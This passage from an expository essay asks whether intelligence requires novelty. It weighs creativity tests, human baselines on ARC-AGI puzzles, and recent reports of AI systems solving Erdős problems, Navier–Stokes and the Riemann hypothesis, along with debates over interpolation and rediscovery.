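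Bringsjord can avoid this problem because he doubts that neuroscience could ever be complete in this sense. He holds that people have free will, and in a 2001 book he defends the view that human thinking goes beyond anything a computer can do. If he is right, no account of Dickinson's mechanisms would explain her poems. But the test gives no reason to believe this to someone who doesn't already.

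A better repair is to ask whether the designer supplied the idea, not whether the designer can explain it. Ferrucci supplied the bleeding suns in BRUTUS, but Dickinson's parents and teachers didn't supply her poems, even if science might one day explain them. This version is closer to what Lovelace wrote and to Deutsch's question about where the knowledge came from. The answer is mixed for a language model. Its engineers didn't supply the lighthouse or the widow, but thousands of earlier poets may have supplied most of both, although Dickinson had read other poets too.

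### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl replaced the condition about explanation with a challenge. A human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story, and any constraints that can be expressed in ordinary language. His example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, and the girl he loves has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine has to produce a work of that type that meets every constraint to the judge's satisfaction. A referee can veto a challenge that would be unrealistic for an average person.

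The work need only be as good as an average unskilled person could manage. The constraints are meant to make copying useless, since the machine is unlikely to find a story with that particular cat on the internet. Riedl argued that writing such a story takes common sense, planning and some grasp of what characters believe and feel, so the test would measure intelligence as well as creativity.

To compare machines, each judge starts with one constraint and adds another each time until the machine fails. The machine's score is the number of constraints at which it failed, averaged over all the judges, so a machine that fails at four, six and eight constraints scores six. (Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, which is strictly one fewer.) There is no pass mark, and Riedl regards success as a strong indicator of intelligence, not as its definition. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*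 (2025) interprets him in much the same way, taking performance no worse than an average person's as compelling evidence.

The test requires a new product, but most of its difficulty comes from the new situation, because the machine can't prepare for constraints that a judge thinks up on the spot. Combinational creativity is enough to pass. According to Riedl, no story generator could meet complex constraints in 2014, but chatbots now get requests of this kind every day.

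### A discovery of Einstein's rank

Some people in AI now propose a much harder standard. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested giving a system only what people knew before Albert Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it makes them too. In a 2025 interview he put the cut-off at about 1900 and asked for both special and general relativity, but in early 2026 he put it at 1911 and asked for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

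The difference is large. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, and Einstein had argued that gravity bends light. A system with a 1911 cut-off would start with much of the groundwork done. It would still have to discover general relativity, which was a major advance, but it wouldn't have to notice that the ordinary idea of time was wrong.

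Hassabis has made a similar point about games. AlphaGo, which his company built, found a brilliant new move in Go, but he would like to see a system invent a game as deep and elegant as Go itself. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo showed exploratory creativity, and Hassabis is asking for transformational creativity. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argued in a 2025 essay that AI developers were producing excellent students, who answer other people's questions, whereas Einstein's achievement was to question what everyone else took for granted.

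Hassabis proposes his test for AGI, not for intelligence in general. He reasons that AGI should be able to do whatever the human brain can do, and that Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's. This is a coherent way to judge what a kind of system could potentially do, but it would be a bizarre way to judge individuals, because almost every physicist in history would fail.

The experiment would also be hard to run fairly. Physicists wrote far less before 1911 than they have since, so a model trained only on older text might fail for lack of data. If the training data included even one later textbook, the model might succeed by remembering the answer. A more practical test is to wait for a model to make a comparable discovery that nobody has yet made.

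In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose quantum gravity. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

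## Whether ordinary people meet the novelty requirements

Nobody has yet produced an accepted theory of quantum gravity, so no human has passed the test that would convince Deutsch that a machine creates explanations. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he was describing a sufficient condition, which can be arbitrarily demanding. But if intelligence requires a certain kind of novelty, a person without it isn't intelligent either, so the requirement has to be one that people can meet.

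Turing thought most human minds produce few ideas. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Most minds, he wrote, seem to be "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were very definitely subcritical, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

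A subcritical mind can still produce new ideas. Suppose each idea leads on average to r more, each of those to r more, and so on. If r is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of r/(1 − r) new ideas, which is one when r is 0.5 and nine when r is 0.9. Turing had no measurements of r, and he described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument. He also didn't say that thinking requires a supercritical mind. If it did, and if he was roughly right that most people's minds are subcritical, most people would not be thinking.

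### How many people have created something new

Psychologists have found it easier to count achievements than ideas. *Reliability, Validity, and Factor Structure of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire* (Carson, Peterson and Higgins, 2005) introduced a questionnaire about ten areas, including music, creative writing, inventions and cooking. In each area, people score zero if they have no training or recognized talent, a little if they have taken lessons, and much more if they have won prizes or national attention. The scores form an "inverted J", with most people near the bottom and a few very far above them. Carson and colleagues had expected this because they assumed that only a minority achieve much in any creative field.

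Output is just as uneven among people who do creative work for a living. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about twenty-five with two, eleven with three and one with ten. If the rule held exactly, 61% of authors would have published only once. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the most productive tenth of contributors to a field typically produce about half of the work, and the least productive half only about 15%.

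Most people never patent an invention or publish a scientific paper. Alex Bell and colleagues linked American patents to tax records and found about 1.2 million inventors between 1996 and 2014, or roughly 0.5% of American adults. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted about 15 million people who published a scientific paper between 1996 and 2011, around 0.3% of the world's adults. Both figures overstate how many people have discovered something, because many papers report little that is new and many patents cover small improvements.

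Patent counts also understate how many people invent things, since some inventors never apply for a patent. In a 2012 survey, Eric von Hippel and colleagues found that 6.1% of British adults had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years, not counting homemade copies of things already on sale. That is many times the share who hold patents, but about 94% of adults had still not done this.

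### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC-AGI puzzles test how people cope with a new situation, whatever they have achieved elsewhere. People usually say that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles in the recent versions. This is true of humans as a group, because at least one person can solve each puzzle, but any one person may solve far fewer.

*H-ARC* (2024) reports a study of the original version of ARC in which about ten online participants tried each puzzle, with three attempts apiece. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one participant found the solution, but average scores were 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles.

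In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within their first two tries, so every remaining task counts as solved by people. Participants answered correctly in 62% of their attempts, though other ways of counting give 66% or 75%.

The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* gives a lower estimate for the 120 tasks used for AI systems' published scores. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, so the average person would get 53% or less. Its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120. He also argues that some very hard tasks pass the two-solver rule by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, two or more out of ten testers will still solve it about 26% of the time.

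These averages may understate what people can do. The testers had ninety minutes and earned five dollars for each success, so they could earn the most by skipping tasks that looked hard. The post also suggests that some tasks have more than one reasonable answer, in which case even a perfect reasoner would sometimes pick the wrong one.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the latest version, says that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level and revised those that fell short. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, while two out of fourteen finished the hardest. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

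People who failed to finish had often learned a lot. The hardest public game has nine levels, and each of its ten best players completed at least six. But the standard for a 100% score on each level is a roughly middling performance among the people who completed it, ignoring those who got stuck, so 100% doesn't represent an average member of the public. Somebody who needs twice as many moves as that standard gets a quarter of the credit.

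A pass mark of 100% would exclude most of the people whose results justify the slogan. The same results fit a modest requirement much better, because ordinary people can often work out rules they have never seen before without any training. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between success and a person's occupation, programming skill or background in mathematics.

### Four levels of creativity

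In 2009 the psychologists James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto divided creativity into four levels. Researchers had usually contrasted everyday creativity, or "little-c", with eminent creativity, or "Big-C". Neither category fit well for a pupil who has a small insight of her own, or for a professional who does original work but will never be famous, so Kaufman and Beghetto added a level for each.

| Level | What it takes | An example from cooking |
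|---|---|---|
| Mini-c | An insight that is new and meaningful to the person who has it | A child discovers that salt makes melon taste sweeter |
| Little-c | Everyday creativity that other people can recognize | A man invents a pie to use up leftovers, and a neighbour asks for the recipe |
| Pro-c | Original work of professional standard, usually after years of practice | A chef develops dishes that other restaurants copy |
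| Big-C | Work that changes a field and outlasts its maker | Auguste Escoffier reorganizes French cooking around 1900 |

Mini-c is close to Boden's personal novelty, and everyone who has learned anything by thinking about it has shown some mini-c. Most people probably reach little-c now and then. The counts of patents and papers suggest Pro-c is limited to a small minority, and Big-C is so rare that historians usually can't identify it until long afterwards.

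An argument against machines can shift between these levels without anyone noticing. For example, a speaker might say that people are creative, thinking of Mozart, and then object that a program has never written anything like *Don Giovanni*, though most people haven't either.

### When the bar excludes people

Suppose somebody requires creativity at the level of Pro-c or above, and requires each individual to have shown it. The difficulty is easy to set out:

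1. Nothing is intelligent unless it has created something new at that level.
2. Most people have created nothing new at that level.
3. So most people are not intelligent.

If intelligence requires a certain level of novelty, and ordinary people do not reach that level, then ordinary people are not intelligent. That conclusion is absurd, and the evidence that ordinary people fall short is good, so the requirement must be rejected. Lowering the level until ordinary people reach it would avoid the conclusion, but it would also make the requirement easier for machines to meet.

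One reader on Leiter Reports says that current models fall short of peak human intelligence, and that someone could reasonably use that as the standard. It would suit the question of whether a machine equals the best human minds, but it is stricter than the ordinary standard for intelligence, since people don't usually say that a competent dentist lacks intelligence because she isn't Einstein.

Another reader thinks language models can only interpolate, or roughly, fill gaps between examples they have learned from, but adds that most of what people do is interpolation too, "including in science". A third replies that it is hard to distinguish interpolating from going beyond the examples, because a sentence or image can vary in so many ways at once that nearly every new one lies outside the range of the old ones. If he is right, "it only interpolates" is too vague a reason to deny that a person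 or a machine is intelligent.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. The word combines anthropocentrism, which makes people the standard, with confabulation, which is sincerely giving a false account of why one did something. Buckner was writing about animals. When a chimpanzee takes only the food that a dominant rival can't see, sceptics may say it is merely responding to cues, such as where the rival is facing, and doesn't understand what the rival sees. But people also rely heavily on such cues, and may only afterwards describe themselves as having reasoned about another person's mind. By the sceptics' standard, much of human social life wouldn't show an understanding of other minds either.

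Buckner later made the same complaint about comparisons between people and neural networks. He proposes finding out what people actually do on the task, under similar conditions, before saying what the other creature or machine lacks. People may still turn out to be much better, even when nobody exaggerates their abilities, so this approach doesn't favour machines in advance. It would also catch the opposite mistake, where an enthusiast plays down what people can do to make a program look clever.

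Philosophers who write about animals use an argument with the same structure. Newborn babies can't reason or use language, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. So anyone who says that pigs don't matter morally because they lack these abilities must either deny that these people matter or find a different basis for excluding pigs. Peter Singer made the argument well known in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Many philosophers call it the argument from marginal cases, but Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap", because the argument depends on an overlap in abilities between humans and other animals and can be made without calling anyone marginal.

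The argument about novelty is harder to escape than the ethical one, because nearly everybody has failed to make a historic discovery, while the humans in the ethical argument are a minority. But its conclusion is easier to accept, because denying that most people are intelligent is merely odd and not monstrous, as it would be to deny that babies matter. A defender could accept that conclusion and say that he uses "intelligent" for what everyone else calls genius. He would then be right that most machines aren't intelligent, but this would give a firm no reason to reconsider replacing its accountants with software.

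### New sentences and new skills

Many people who say intelligence requires novelty have everyday abilities in mind, not genius. Chomsky was thinking of the new sentences in ordinary conversation, and Deutsch includes toddlers who are learning to talk. People also deal with something new when they learn to drive, get used to a new boss, or work out how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase.

Ordinary children have even created a language. From the late 1970s, deaf children in Managua, most of whom had grown up among hearing people, came together in new schools whose teachers did not sign. The children built a shared system out of the gestures they had used at home, and younger children who joined later made its grammar more regular. Nicaraguan Sign Language was new to the world, although nobody had chosen the children for their talent.

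This reply answers the claim that novelty requirements exclude most people, at least when the requirement is mini-c or little-c creativity. It doesn't make the requirement trivial for machines, because even a task that children learn to do, such as tying shoelaces, can be hard to build a robot for. But a defender who gives this reply has to show that a machine fails at what toddlers do, and can't switch to citing Mozart or Einstein once a machine meets the everyday standard.

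### A capacity and a record

A defender can also say that intelligence requires the capacity to create something new, whether or not a person ever uses it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A brilliant medieval peasant who never learned to read would have published nothing, but that wouldn't show that she had no ideas.

There is good evidence that a person's record depends on more than ability. Bell and colleagues found that American children from the richest 1% of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Part of the gap remained among children with similar mathematics marks at about age eight. Chance matters as well. Simonton has argued that each work a scientist or composer produces has roughly the same odds of success, so those with the most successes are mainly those who tried most often. The questionnaire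 results are also consistent with this. When 39 people each made a collage, artists' ratings of the collages had a correlation of 0.59 with the makers' scores for past achievement, so a person's record is related to present ability but leaves a lot of it unexplained.

Whether ordinary people have the capacity for novelty depends on what "capacity" means. Aristotle distinguished two senses in which someone can know something. A sleeping Frenchwoman can speak French in the sense that she will if you wake her, while a newborn baby can speak it only in the sense that she could learn. Most adults can cope with small novelties in the first sense. If most of them can make important discoveries at all, it is in the second sense, after long education and perhaps with a lot of luck.

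If people qualify because they could discover something after enough learning, as a baby might, then machines should be able to qualify the same way. A program that has discovered nothing might discover something after more training. Someone who denies this needs evidence beyond the program's lack of discoveries, since a peasant's lack of discoveries doesn't prove inability either. Hassabis's argument that ordinary brains share their basic design with Einstein's is the right type of evidence for people. A defender could fairly say that we have no such evidence for a given machine, which is a reason for doubt that later results might remove.

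The version that requires a capacity for novelty is therefore defensible, but only if its defenders say what would show that a person or machine has or lacks that capacity. Otherwise, they can attribute it to every person and deny it to every machine, regardless of how either behaves.

### The species and the culture

Looking at individuals at all may be a mistake. Pothos and Widdows connect humanity's greatest achievements with "communities of knowledge", a phrase from Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman. Even simple parts of modern life depend on contributions from huge numbers of people, each of whom knows at most a little of what the community knows. Humanity makes more than a billion mobile phones a year, though no single person could make one from raw materials. Language, and especially writing, lets people who have never met build on one another's work.

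The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success comes mainly from knowledge accumulated over generations, rather than from individuals solving problems on the spot. He uses cases like that of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely, and badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. A third member of the party, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

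If the novelty requirement applies to species or cultures, humanity meets it easily, even though most people invent nothing. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued similarly in 1986 when he defended human rights against the species-overlap argument. He said that rights belong to beings of a certain kind, so human beings shouldn't be tested one by one for the capacity for moral judgement.

James Rachels objected to judging individuals by what is normal for their kind. He imagined a chimpanzee that learns to read and speak English and wants to attend university. Turning it away because chimpanzees in general can't read would be ridiculous, since this one can. Pothos and Widdows unintentionally raise a similar problem. They count pigeons' ability to find their way home as intelligence in the species, but they wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for doing it. By the same reasoning, humanity's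 discovery of general relativity doesn't make any particular person intelligent.

The cultural version also makes it harder to say who belongs to the community. Language models learned from the community's writings, and some people now use them to write more. A defender can say that a model is only a tool of the community, like a printing press. That may be correct, but it depends on what the model contributes, so we still have to assess individuals. A lot of evidence supports the requirement as a claim about how civilizations achieve things, but it doesn't settle whether a particular person or machine is intelligent.

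### Requirements that people can meet

Many ordinary people have never produced anything historically new or reached the Pro-c or Big-C level of creativity, so a definition of intelligence can't reasonably require individuals to have done so. They can meet a requirement of personal novelty, and they can also meet Deutsch's requirement to create explanations, since even children can.

Ordinary people can meet a requirement to handle novel situations if they need to cope with only some unfamiliar problems, not most. Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, which people use on problems where prior knowledge is little help, from crystallized abilities such as vocabulary. As Pothos and Widdows note, fluid abilities tend to decline with age while crystallized ones grow. A definition based only on speed at unfamiliar puzzles would therefore rate most judges as less intelligent than they were at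 twenty-two, despite the knowledge they have gained since.

A definition of intelligence that requires learning must also specify what kind. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer retain new facts or remember people he had just met, yet his IQ two years later was 112, a little above average. He could work on a new problem while he kept it in mind. Over several days he also got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had forgotten practising. A definition that requires adapting to the task at hand would include him, but one that requires remembering new facts the next day would exclude him even though he was plainly intelligent.

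Historical novelty is still useful as evidence that a solution wasn't copied. When a schoolgirl proves Pythagoras's theorem by herself, her teacher can be fairly sure that she didn't copy the proof, but nobody can be sure of that with a system trained on thousands of geometry books. A problem that nobody has solved is a better test for such a system, though failing it would count just as little against the system as against the girl.

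## Whether machines meet the novelty requirements

In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. If the system deserves much of the credit, a machine has met a requirement of historical novelty that very few people could meet. The evidence on lesser kinds of novelty is more mixed, partly because some of the best studies used models that are now old.

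### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

When ARC Prize released the second version of its ARC-AGI puzzles in March 2025, the leading AI systems solved only a few per cent of them. In February 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, well above the average person's score.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes the model's moves back.

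With the Standard harness, Astra lost its private reasoning between requests and kept only the notes it had written. With the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its reasoning and condensed the record when it grew too long. This run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

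ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled its models' scores. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from the harness, but the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still large.

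The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking. On 96% of the levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer moves than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, but most of the human players had presumably played video games before too. A bigger limitation is that every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which has no clear measure of success and has to be adjusted when guests change their minds.

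GPT-6.2 Astra is also no longer the strongest model. By 17 November, it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, on Artificial Analysis' general index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

### Ideas that are new to the machine

The Divergent Association Task is a quick psychological test of whether someone can think of unrelated things. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer gives the list a higher score the less often the words appear in similar contexts. For example, "cat" and "treaty" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

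*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the better-scoring half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth averaged even higher. People also did better than the models at writing haiku, film synopses and very short stories.

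GPT-4's lists were much alike. About 70% of them contained the word "microscope", whereas the most common word among people appeared in little more than 1% of lists. A single list from GPT-4 can look imaginative even though the model often repeats words across lists. A person who took the test a hundred times would probably repeat words too, so it may be fairer to compare GPT-4 with one person than with many people. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse.

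In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested a task closer to real work, which was coming up with research ideas. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write up one new idea each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. Other experts rated the ideas for novelty on a ten-point scale without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' averaged 4.84.

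The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas. Most of them came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it only a little above the middle of their past ideas. The model had to generate many ideas to do so well, because only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct.

In a second study, Si and his colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers again didn't know which ideas came from the model. Scores fell far more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, which erased the model's lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher. The model was better at proposing ideas that sounded new than ideas that led to good research. Boden's definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, so the first study alone would have overstated how well the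 model met it.

Mathematics provides a stricter test of personal novelty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, so a model can't have read the answers. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees judged the results. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The systems had to find these solutions themselves, though the solutions were not historically new because the mathematicians had already solved the problems.

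### Problems that nobody had solved

Machines produced historically new things before modern chatbots existed. In 2016, an unexpected move, the 37th of the second game, helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in ten thousand times. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks mathematics may now have had its equivalent of move 37.

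Historical novelty is easier to check in mathematics than in most fields, because mathematicians keep track of which problems are unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. For a test by the research organization Epoch AI, Bloom picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting, all of them open in August 2026.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. They had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic axioms.

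GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and bigger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. Computing for all the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000.

Specialists had failed for decades to solve many of these 68 problems, and nearly any mathematician who spent three days on each would score zero, so solving two is a better result than it sounds. Having to write proofs in Lean also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model can therefore find a proof, but the money can run out before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

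By 29 October, people and machines between them had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that the others could contain errors.

Companies' announcements are less informative than Epoch's test in one respect. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, their cost, or how much people helped. A company that announces ten solutions might have tried twenty problems or two thousand. These omissions make it harder to estimate how reliable a model is, but they don't make a correct proof any less new. People report their failures even more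 rarely, and nobody knows how many mathematicians gave up on each of Erdős's problems.

OpenAI's most prominent claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026, gave a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct.

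The Riemann hypothesis, which is more famous still, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it sets tight limits on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had developed with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let an error through.

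A checker cannot tell whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. This is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis than for a newly translated problem, because the library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. He also claims a more general theorem, which the certificate doesn't cover. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

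### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Deutsch's requirement is harder to assess, because he asks for new explanations, and a proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans", and that mathematicians didn't learn much from it as it stood. The Fields medalist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof.

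Some of the difficulty is the proof's length. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Most of the original was evidently unnecessary, and experts may find an explanation once they have removed the remaining unnecessary lines.

People have also published proofs that others couldn't follow at first. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, in papers from 2002 and 2003 so brief that other mathematicians needed about three years to fill in the details. Nobody doubts that he understood his proof, partly because he lectured on it and answered questions. A model can answer questions too, and if it could explain to experts the main ideas of its proof and what would go wrong without each one, it would be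 hard to deny that it had an explanation. Until somebody tests this properly, machine proofs show historical novelty more clearly than they show what Deutsch requires.

### Familiar ideas in new combinations

Another doubt is that the machines only recombine methods that people invented. When mathematicians examined OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that the company announced in October, they recognized much of it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating describes its ideas as ones that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put together. His first impression was that the Riemann proof worked quite differently.

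In March 2026, before anyone had a proof, Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis because they were "pretty sure" that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either the proof contains something like that, or he and others were wrong about what the problem needed. Nobody can tell which from the number of lines in the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked, and that experts need time to distinguish an important new idea from old ideas presented in a new way.

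Many great human discoveries were combinations of existing ideas. Charles Darwin developed the theory of natural selection by combining Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply with what breeders knew about inherited differences. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had also read Malthus, arrived at the same theory independently. All the main ideas were available to any well-read naturalist, but only a few people put them together, and historians still credit Darwin with ideas of his own.

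Combining known methods is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, but some combinations are much harder to find than others. Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He calls the solutions to three better-known problems a watershed, because mathematicians had written many papers about those problems and made only partial progress.

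### What "it only interpolates" means

Whether a language model only interpolates depends on how interpolation is defined. The definition is easy when the data contain only one measurement, such as height. If the people in a sample are between 150 and 200 centimetres tall, a prediction for someone 170 centimetres tall is interpolation, and one for someone 210 centimetres tall is extrapolation.

With two measurements, such as height and weight, each person is a point on a chart. A rubber band stretched around all the points encloses a region called the convex hull, and a new person who falls inside it is a case of interpolation. The same idea works with any number of measurements.

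Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun used this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) and pointed out that the region almost never contains a new example when there are many measurements. A simpler calculation shows why. Given a sample of 1,000 people, the chance that a new person falls within the sample's range on any one measurement is 999/1001, or about 99.8%. With 1,000 unrelated measurements, the chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13%. The rubber-band region lies inside those ranges and is much smaller, so the chance of landing in it is lower still.

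Collecting more examples doesn't help much. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the region enclosed by the examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. A small black-and-white picture of a handwritten numeral has 784 pixels, each of which counts as a dimension, and for 784 dimensions the number of examples needed is 116 digits long.

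Real images are not spread evenly, because most arrangements of pixels look like static. So Balestriero and colleagues checked some standard image collections and found that new images nearly always lay outside the region. The same was true of the condensed descriptions that trained networks make of images. A network that correctly reads a new 7 is therefore extrapolating by this definition, although people wouldn't usually call that a discovery.

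A critic can reply that this is the wrong definition. For example, a network that has seen a face from the front and from the side might have to recognize it half turned. The new picture is halfway between the old ones if we describe them by the angle of the head, but not if we describe them by their pixels, because averaging the pixels of the two old pictures gives a blur with three eyes. Whether the network interpolates therefore depends on how we describe the pictures, and there is no agreed description for proofs or stories. Without one, neither the claim that a proof is only interpolation nor the claim that it is extrapolation has a definite meaning.

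Researchers can measure how much worse a model gets as tasks become less like its training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, though the decoding method was the same. This was good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiarity. People rely on it too, for example when they read a misprinted word as the correct one. A fair comparison would test how far people's scores fall on the same ciphers.

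### Results that were already in print

A model can appear to discover a result that it has found in existing text. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers.

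Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or took a good deal from it without acknowledgement. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions a recent dispute over an OpenAI paper in which a model may have built new mathematical theory instead of only solving an existing problem. Critics say the paper should have cited earlier work that makes the theory look less new.

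People also rediscover things. In 1994 the medical journal *Diabetes Care* published Mary Tai's method for finding the area under a curve. It was the trapezium rule, which many pupils learn at school and which Babylonian astronomers used in some form more than two thousand years ago. Readers made fun of her, but if she worked it out herself, it was new to her.

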